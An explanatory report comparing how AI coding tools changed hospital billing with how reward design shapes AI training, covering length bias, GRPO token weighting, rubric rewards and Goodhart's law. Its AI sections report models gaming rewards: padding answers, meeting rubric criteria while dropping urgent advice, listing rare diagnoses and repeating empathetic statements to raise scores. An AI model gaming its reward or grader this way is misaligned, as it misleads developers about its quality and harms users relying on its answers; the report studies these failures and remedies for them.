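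The association published its larger estimate in September 2026. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that more complex billing for hospital stays cost its member insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. The association also found more diagnoses of anemia but no increase in transfusions.

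According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), many of the added diagnoses may rest on a single laboratory value, which the association says makes them easy for AI to detect. This mechanism is plausible, but the $942 million is the estimated cost of the whole rise in recorded complexity since 2023, and some of that rise would presumably have happened without AI. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the estimated cost is less than $5 per person per year.

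An earlier estimate by the same association put the extra cost at $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, from mid-2022 to early 2025. HFMA (2026), a professional group for health care finance staff, reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" this spending, but Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, called the link suggestive but not definitive. The two estimates overlap in time, so adding them together could count some spending twice.

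### What each side has at stake

Hospitals mainly reply that patients really are sicker. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published the month before the $942 million estimate, the American Hospital Association points to an aging population, more chronic disease, and simpler cases moving out of hospitals. The association also says that coding guidelines have changed and that hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly.

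As evidence, the association reports that the average case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate this index from payment categories, which depend on the diagnoses in dispute. If software added a secondary diagnosis to every chart, the index would rise without anyone getting sicker. Aging also can't explain why a diagnosis in new mothers tripled in three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

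LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that makers of coding software say their tools correct years of under-documentation and blame the billing system for the dispute. The maternity figures suggest that there was some under-documentation. But these companies also sell their products partly on revenue. Wennberg and colleagues quote one vendor that promises an extra $13,000 per clinician per year and another that advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. A tool that only made records more accurate would sometimes remove diagnoses, but no vendor seems to advertise this.

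Insurers also have a stake in how rising costs are explained. *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* (Gale, 2025) reports that Elevance Health and Centene told investors that aggressive coding by providers was hurting their results. It is easier for an insurer's managers to blame hospitals than to admit that they set premiums too low. In a survey described in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026), nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs, but the survey measures insurers' beliefs rather than the tools' effect on costs.

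Insurers also gain from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illness. The American Hospital Association cites MedPAC's estimate that upcoding, or recording illness as more severe than is justified, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. An insurer can therefore argue that its members are very sick when it bills Medicare, while also arguing that hospitals exaggerate patients' illness when they bill the insurer.

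Some insurers have acted without waiting for better evidence. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to Digital Health Insights. Hospitals complain that such programs often cut payments before anyone has read the note. This gives doctors a new reason to write longer notes, which are easier to defend on appeal. If such programs spread, they could bring back some of the pressure to write defensively that the billing reforms were meant to remove.

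### Fuller recording or inflation

Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the insurers' association, acknowledged that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was the more likely explanation, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

Claims data can't show whether coding software is correcting omissions or adding false diagnoses. A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 deliveries a year, and 80 of the women have anemia by an agreed clinical standard. In the first year, its coders record 40 cases, all correct. After the hospital buys coding software, it records 120, of which 80 are correct. The hospital can point to 40 charts where the software fixed an omission, and the insurer can point to 40 where it added a false diagnosis, but the claims show only that the number of recorded cases tripled.

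To tell the two apart, reviewers would have to read a random sample of charts from before and after the software arrived, without knowing which period each chart came from. The sample would also need to include patients without the diagnosis. The insurer's audit of maternity cases checked only women with the diagnosis, so it could find false diagnoses but not omissions. A simpler check works for conditions that are diagnosed from a laboratory value. For example, if the typical hemoglobin level among women newly diagnosed with anemia is close to normal, the hospital has probably loosened its standard.

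Showing that AI caused the change requires a different comparison, such as between coding in departments randomly chosen to get the software first and coding in departments still waiting for it. Inova's staggered rollout of scribes came close to this, but clinicians chose when to use the tool, and the study's main outcomes did not include billing levels.

For office visits, auditors could check the note against the AI scribe's recording. Auditors of older notes could not tell whether a doctor had asked about ten body systems. A recording would show whether the doctor discussed the rejected treatment that raised the visit's billing level. But keeping recordings for auditors would mean storing patients' private conversations, and some of the Dutch patients and GPs already worried about where the transcripts went.

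Even accurate coding can raise costs, as the Peterson Health Technology Institute points out. Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for a simple admission and $15,000 for a complex one, prices it set when hospitals recorded less. If half of admissions count as complex, the average payment is $12,500. If software correctly raises that share to 60 percent, the average becomes $13,000, and the insurer pays 4 percent more for the same patients and the same care.

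Participants in the institute's workshop generally favored adjusting prices in response. In this example, cutting both prices by just under 4 percent would bring the average back to $12,500. But a hospital without the software would still record half of its admissions as complex, so it would receive about $480 less per admission on average. The institute notes that such hospitals are more often small, rural and independent. It suggests lowering prices for levels 4 and 5 only at practices where coding intensity jumps suddenly. This would spare those hospitals but could penalize a practice that had simply started to record its work properly.

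## Experiments on length in AI training

AI scribes may write long drafts partly because of how developers trained the language models inside them. Researchers can test how training affects length much more directly than they can test what lengthened clinical notes, because they can train the same model twice with different rewards and compare the answers.

### How a padded answer wins

The split of a score into quality and length can be written as:

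score = quality + β × length

Here β is the number of points a scorer adds per unit of length at equal quality. Suppose β is half a point per 100 words, and someone asks an AI system about a calf that has been sore since a flight. One answer explains in 100 words that this could be a blood clot and that a doctor should check it today. Another takes 400 words because it puts general tips on stretching, shoes and drinking water before the same advice.

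| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Padded | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The extra 300 words lower the padded answer's quality by one point, so on quality alone the usual formula predicts that people prefer the short answer 73 percent of the time. The length bonus adds one and a half points, which puts the padded answer ahead by half a point, and the reward model predicts that people prefer it 62 percent of the time.

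A reward bias too small to change many rankings can still change how a model writes. In theory, fully optimizing a reward multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one answer rather than another by e^(d/k), where d is the difference in score and k is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment with k = 0.02. At that setting, a 0.1-point difference would multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, though real training stops well short of this limit.

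### Raters, judges and formulas

Human raters often prefer longer answers, perhaps because longer answers are more likely to contain what the raters were looking for. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues drew attention to the link between length and reward. *λ-GRPO* (2025) summarizes the early evidence as showing that much of the gain in reward came from longer answers rather than better ones.

Language models used as judges can also favor long answers. This bias distorts benchmark results as well as training, because many benchmarks rely on such judges. In 2024, a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat answers, addressed this bias by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long.

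Correcting a judge before training may not be enough, because the model can learn to write answers unlike those used to check the judge. Developers can also monitor length during training and recalibrate the judge if answers get longer but the model doesn't solve more tasks.

Answers can grow even when the reward is unbiased, because of how the training formula weights tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. The best-known case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to each question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

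advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original version also divides each answer's effect by its number of tokens. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

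| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Effect per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.010 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. Training therefore favors longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

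Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and the division by length, so every token counts the same. They report that this stops wrong answers from getting steadily longer. They also found the division by length in popular open-source versions of an older method, PPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

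DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote longer answers as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may account for some of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their argument by comparing two simpler training methods. Training on both right and wrong answers produced longer text than training on right answers alone.

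The effect may be small at first. In *R²PO* (2026), a model's wrong answers to school math problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while its right answers stayed at 212. The test had only 100 problems, so the averages for wrong answers come from even fewer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones under GRPO. But models may write more on hard problems, which they are more likely to get wrong, and in *R²PO* the wrong answers were already longer before training.

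### Rescaling the reward

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to write better chat answers. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that reduces the reward for long answers. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, with average token counts in parentheses.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
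|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the larger model's gain on Arena-Hard, raising its score to 90.6, and rescaling added only 2.2 points. It is more striking that the model didn't need the extra 1,165 tokens per answer. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers nearly tripled in length under ordinary training and its score fell by 6.2 points. The paper cites the length-controlled version of that benchmark, which may be why the extra text didn't help.

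Token weighting probably did not cause this growth, because the GRPO formula that Li and colleagues give omits the division by length. If their software matches the formula, the reward model is the more likely cause.

Their method multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers the model's answers to the same question, so hard questions can have longer answers. At the setting used, α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60 percent. The longer answer therefore needs a reward about 25 percent higher before the reduction to match the shorter one after it.

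The more obvious method is to subtract a penalty for length, but this lets the model score well without doing the task. Suppose a full answer of average length scores 0.8 and a stub a tenth as long scores 0.4. If the penalty is proportional to length and equals 0.5 at average length, the full answer drops to 0.30 and the stub to 0.35. With rescaling, they get 0.60 and 0.39, and an answer that scores zero stays at zero however short it is. In the experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered performance on the task at every strength tested.

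Fixed limits also lowered scores on problems that need long answers. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, a model scored 32.5 on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 41.0 under ordinary GRPO and 44.0 with rescaling. On an easier set of problems, the same limit lowered the score by less than one point. Rescaling also did poorly when α was 1, making answers much shorter but little better than the starting model's.

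### When only length is corrected

A length penalty can also change things other than length. For *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO and a standard reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
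| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | No change | No change |

The length penalty made answers 17 percent shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. The correction would have looked successful if judged only by length and the multiple-choice test.

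Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from one bias to another. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" use tokens and tend to get lower scores from reward models, so under a length penalty, dropping them raises the reward in two ways. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the small rise in confidence led to the large loss of accuracy. The penalty may simply have damaged the model, since it was the subtractive kind that worked badly for Li and colleagues. The tendency to agree with users did not change significantly, so the pressure did not spread to every known bias.

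In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, which score AI answers, on sets of three answers to the same math problem: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one of 184 words and a padded correct one of 477 words. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Some newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for verbosity, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

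The newer reward models still had other biases. Across the five, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer expressed doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models picked it in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even though they could pick the right answer without the suggestion. These figures don't show that correcting length made the other biases worse, because the paper doesn't compare the reward models with versions from before the correction.

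The direction of a length bias can also depend on the task. Li and colleagues' chat experiment, in which answers doubled in length, used one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues describe as penalizing verbosity in math. On a broader collection of prompts, that model's scores rose somewhat with length (a correlation of 0.27). A developer who tested it only on math might conclude that it needed a bonus for long answers.

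A similar problem affected a published correction that adjusts scores after the reward model produces them. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models, the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts on AlpacaEval, four of the five models ended up favoring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before the correction. The correction also lowered accuracy on school math by 3.6 points when one of the reward models selected the best of many answers.

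Fein and colleagues' own correction, which removes the part of a reward model's internal activity that tracks length, did better on this test, raising accuracy on school math from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. They used it to select among finished answers and did not train a new model with it. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to rule out the possibility that the correction had moved the bias to another feature. Twelve of the papers reported better answers after training or selection but did not track other features that might have changed.

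### How a rubric computes a score

Rubric rewards count the criteria an answer meets, much as the old billing rules counted documented elements. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its formula:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points

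Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points, which lower the numerator but are not counted in the denominator. An invented rubric for the sore calf question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor should check the calf today | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Names warning signs such as shortness of breath | +4 | Met | Met |
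| Explains why long flights can cause clots | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests walking around on future flights | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions drinking enough water | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends massaging the calf | −6 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

The padded answer leaves out the most urgent advice and still gets the same score. If it also recommended a massage, which could dislodge a clot, its score would fall to 30 percent. The negative criterion deducts points for that mistake but not for length, so an answer that met all five positive criteria would score 100 percent whether it took 80 words or 800.

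In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such checklists to train models. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labeled each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). The reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so meeting four optional criteria added more to the reward than meeting one essential criterion.

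They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation," so avoiding a mistake earns credit. An answer can lose that credit by adding a false statement, which gives the model some reason not to write too much. But this works only if the judge notices the mistake, and it doesn't penalize text that is true but useless.

In another version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, scoring up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's grade without a checklist. But HealthBench is also a set of checklists, and the same model served as judge in training and in the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. Padding is less likely to explain the gain of up to 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test.

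### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether such gains mean better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to check answers against the criteria. Three leading models from different companies then judged the results.

Under the weak checker, a growing share of the model's gains came from grading errors. Early in the medical training, all three judges rejected 39 percent of the newly credited criteria, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With the strong checker, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weak checker's most common error, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when only one part was met.

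The problem persisted even when the checking was accurate. In the medical run with the strong checker, three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The table gives the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
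|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When judging without the rubric, the judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to prefer a short accurate answer over a long list with several errors, so their preference for shorter text partly reflects those instructions. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain that way, and each added claim could have introduced an error. The judges were language models, and no physician compared the complete answers.

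Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that require leaving something out, or require the judge to verify that the answer is correct, made up 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, in the second.

The trained model's answers grew 1.7-fold on HealthBench's questions, compared with 2.8-fold on the researchers' own. HealthBench gives negative criteria a larger share of the weight, 22.5 percent, but the model never trained on its rubrics, so they can't have restrained padding. Mahmoud and colleagues list adding targeted negative criteria as a next step.

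### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and traced part of it to the way rubrics add up points. Its researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and used an AI judge to score coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score. Appropriateness is based on separate physician-written criteria that the model did not train on, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The results below are for the smaller model.

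| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one grade for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the ordinary sum raised coverage by more than five points, but it cut appropriateness by more than half and made answers four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

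The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as the reward moved when they merely reworded an answer. A model could therefore drop its most important advice, mention one more item and still receive a higher reward.

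Grouping the criteria makes this trade less rewarding. In the calf example, suppose the advice to see a doctor today and the warning signs form one group worth 12 points, the other three positive criteria form a group worth 8, and the massage criterion is left out. The short answer still scores 60 percent, but the padded one loses all credit for the first group and falls to 40 percent.

Failure clauses name something that cancels a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. They penalize the behavior they describe. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points. But removing the clauses reduced appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

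The paper concludes that length is not the cause of the problem, because answers 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so they may have been long enough to obscure the advice. Stronger evidence comes from the model trained with rewritten groups, which scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness even though its answers were longer than the shortened ones, averaging about 9,800 characters.

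None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Training the model to imitate example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as under the best rubric reward, but the model then did worse on a medical exam. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in creative and other writing, where both AI judges preferred the trained model even without a rubric.

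Other researchers change the rubric itself, either before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak criteria before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. Meeting any criterion still raises the reward on average, though, so dropout alone should leave much of the incentive to mention as many items as possible. The paper also measures gaming by having a stronger judge apply the criteria again, which catches credit given in error but can miss harm that no criterion mentions.

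### Test scores adjusted for length

Developers have begun to adjust HealthBench results for length. The usual formula, from a newer version called HealthBench Professional, is

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

At its standard rate, the length adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to answers below 2,000 characters. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical training raised one open model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points while its answers grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After the length adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points.

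The adjustment can also change which model ranks first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a medical model with two leading commercial models on HealthBench Hard, a harder subset with a steeper deduction. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and its adjusted score of 25.25 implies an original score of nearly 42, ahead of both competitors. After adjustment it came last, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.21 and Claude Opus 5 at 31.97.

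These deductions depend only on the number of characters, so an answer loses the same amount for 500 characters about drinking water as for 500 that explain when to call an ambulance. The adjustment also happens after training, so it does not change what a model learns unless developers build it into the reward. KMed-31B's developers did not explicitly limit the length of its answers in the later stages of training.

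## What the billing reforms suggest for designing rewards

The billing reforms removed a flawed proxy from a payment system already in use, and AI developers do roughly the same when they correct a reward. How much developers can learn from the reforms depends on how closely medical billing resembles AI training.

| Billing | AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Developer | A developer can read every answer and train the same model again with another reward. Medicare never saw the visit. |
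| Billing level | Reward | The level sets a payment. The reward changes the model itself. |
| Clinician | Model in training | Clinicians also have professional and legal reasons to do the work well. |
| Template | Learned pattern of writing | A hospital can open a template and delete a line. A developer has to retrain the model or give it new instructions. |
| Auditor | Evaluator who checks answers separately from the reward | Clinicians write with audits in mind. An evaluator's findings change a model only if the developer acts on them. |

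Others have compared AI rewards with human incentives using different examples. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and Anthropic has given the example of scientists who publish many weak papers to advance their careers. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) mentions hospitals that discharge patients too early to meet a target. Extending the comparison to clinical notes goes beyond these sources, and the lessons below are inferences from the billing evidence unless credited to a named source.

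### Motives and speed

A doctor who earns more for recording a normal skin examination still wants to find a patient's blood clot, and could be sued for missing it. A model can't be sued or lose a license, although it has already learned a good deal about useful answers before training with the reward begins.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI and include this difference as a single number, λ. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far behavior follows the score rather than the real goal. If a quality has importance w and the score gives it weight r, its effective weight is

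scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Suppose completeness and clarity matter equally (w = 1 for both) but the evaluation scores only completeness (r = 1). Completeness then has a weight of 1 for both a clinician with λ = 0.3 and a model with λ = 0.9, but clarity has a weight of 0.7 for the clinician and 0.1 for the model. These values of λ are invented, and researchers would have to estimate real ones by comparing behavior with and without the evaluation. If models have the higher λ, a flawed reward distorts their answers more than a flawed payment rule distorts notes, but correcting the reward should also help more.

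Wang and Huang prove that if effort is limited, unscored qualities get too little of it. Their result, like the original multitask model, fits handwritten notes better than templated ones, because templates fill in text with little effort.

Payment also affects notes indirectly, through coders, employers and shared templates. In training, the reward adjusts the model that writes the answers, and the length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* shortened answers within 600 training steps. That clinical notes responded slowly is therefore weak evidence that models will too.

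### Rubrics are the closer match

The old billing rules resemble a rubric reward more than a length-biased reward model, because they rewarded the items in a note rather than its length. The longer note about a cold earned just as much if the doctor replaced most of its review of systems with "all other systems negative." An answer that meets the same criteria in fewer words also keeps its rubric score if the checker is accurate, but a length-biased reward model would lower its score.

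The old billing rules applied the same list of body systems to every patient, while rubric writers can choose criteria for each question, so rubric items are more likely to be relevant. But payment stopped rising once a note reached the top billing level. Under a rubric that adds up points, an answer keeps earning credit until it meets every criterion, which could encourage even longer text.

We can therefore learn more from the reforms about rubrics than about reward models that score length itself. Even for rubrics, the evidence only covers removing items from a list that had little to do with most patients.

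### Incomplete contracts

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards go wrong for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't think of every case, covering more cases takes more work, and some of what they want can't be verified. Medicare had the last problem in particular, because it could not verify the work behind a note.

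People often handle such gaps sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a person and a robot that are both rewarded for each box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot ignores it, but the person walks around it because law and custom supply the term missing from the contract. Medical necessity played a similar role in billing, and most doctors would know without reading the manual that a cold doesn't justify a level 5 visit.

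Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside the reward. A modest way to apply this would be to tell the grader to give no credit for anything irrelevant to the question. The billing experience suggests that this may not be enough, because the medical necessity requirement limited what Medicare paid but gave no one a reason to delete irrelevant text.

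### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail once people select for it or try to raise it. The billing examples in the table are new applications of these categories.

| Variant | What goes wrong | In billing | In AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect error | Some notes with many elements come from doctors who simply write more | Some top-scoring answers benefit from a grader's mistake |
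| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the goal at unusual values | Element counts tracked work on paper but not in notes with 60 default elements | A reward model scores answers far longer than those it learned from |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Hard visits produce long notes, but a longer note doesn't make a visit harder | Informative answers are often long, but extra words needn't inform |
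| Adversarial | Someone with other goals responds to the proxy | A clinic builds a template to reach level 5 | A model deliberately manipulates its grader |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal variant of Goodhart's law. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

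The categories help in choosing a remedy. Better auditing might catch a clinic's template. Counting elements more accurately would not fix the causal problem, because even an accurate count of irrelevant findings is a poor measure of work. Some regressional error remains under any imperfect measure.

### Ceasing to count an item

Deleting a criterion from a rubric is the most direct counterpart of the 2021 reform. This removes the model's incentive to include the item but doesn't create one to leave it out.

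A deleted item may also be important. Doctors still examine patients, although the examination no longer affects payment, because they need the findings. But if a developer deleted the warning-signs criterion from the sore-calf rubric, a model might stop mentioning shortness of breath. Deleting items is therefore riskier for a model with a high λ than it was for doctors, and it makes most sense for items of little value.

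Developers can penalize bad items in a model's answer. The models in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) added rare diseases to every case to earn reward, much as a doctor could add normal findings from unrelated parts of the body to a note. The paper introduced a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case or basic medical knowledge. The billing reforms included no similar penalty.

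### Grading the decision

Medicare now bases payment on the difficulty of the decision or on time. Adding points for harder questions in the same way would have no effect in GRPO, the training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If every answer to a hard question gets two extra points, the average also rises by two, so the comparison doesn't change. Medicare needs to pay more for hard cases because they take more work, but a developer only needs rewards to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

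A more useful counterpart is to grade whether the answer reaches the right decision and explains it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends human judgment as one way to reduce gaming, but warns that people may then try to please the judge. For instance, a model can learn to write text that merely sounds carefully reasoned.

Graders can also reward vagueness. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the checker favored broad diagnoses that matched many diseases. The researchers then compared each diagnosis with closely related wrong ones from the original case, and treated it as too vague if it matched most of those too. This is a good test for short diagnoses but would be harder to build for a whole explanation.

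### Paying for time

Paying for time is probably the worst of these redesigns to copy. In AI training, it would mean rewarding a model for the tokens it writes or the computation it uses.

Paying doctors for time at least has a natural limit, because they have only so many hours in a day. At 2020 rates, stretching a 20-minute visit to 30 minutes would raise it from level 3 to level 4 and add $34.28. A doctor with a full waiting room could instead use those ten minutes for a level 2 visit and earn $46.19. An auditor can also add up the times a doctor reports and check whether they fit into a day.

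Recorded time can still become another piece of standard text. The physician who wrote NEJM's *How Did Our Medical Notes Become So Useless?* (2019) had been told to document more about time spent on counseling, and responded by making a typed shortcut that expanded into a thorough description of it. (This was under the old rules, which also allowed some billing by time.)

A doctor who spends more time with one patient has less time for others, but a model can write 1,000 more tokens without giving up other work. Rewarding tokens is therefore just a length bonus unless the reward also accounts for the compute they use. Extra computation can help with hard problems, but a developer can reward the correct solution and let the model use as much computation as it needs.

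### Paying a flat rate

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage to AI rewards. But a fixed wage works only for people who would do some of the work anyway. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing if every answer gets the same reward.

A milder version is to give the same reward to every answer above a pass mark. In the calf example, an answer could earn 1 point for advising a check today and naming warning signs, and 0 otherwise. Tips on drinking water would then add nothing to the score. The usual objection to flat fees is that doctors would avoid the sickest patients, but this doesn't apply here because the model doesn't choose its questions.

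A limit can become a target, though. Manheim gives the example of airlines that schedule crews close to the maximum legal working hours. A pass mark also gives the model no reason to improve a passing answer or remove padding from it.

Capping a score doesn't necessarily prevent harm either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimizing a measure can be useless or harmful, depending on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A pass mark limits the score, but not how bad a passing answer can be. For example, an answer could meet both criteria and also recommend massaging the calf.

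Developers can also weaken the incentive by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If they raised the penalty strength k from 0.02 to 0.2, a 0.1-point advantage would in theory multiply the odds of an answer by about 1.6 instead of 148. The stronger penalty slows the learning of good habits as well as bad ones.

### Auditing a sample

AI developers have the complete text of each answer, so they can audit answers more easily than Medicare can audit visits. During the training of *Doctor-R1* (2025), a medical model that questions simulated patients, developers read about 50 high-reward conversations a day. Early on, they found the model repeating empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving little information.

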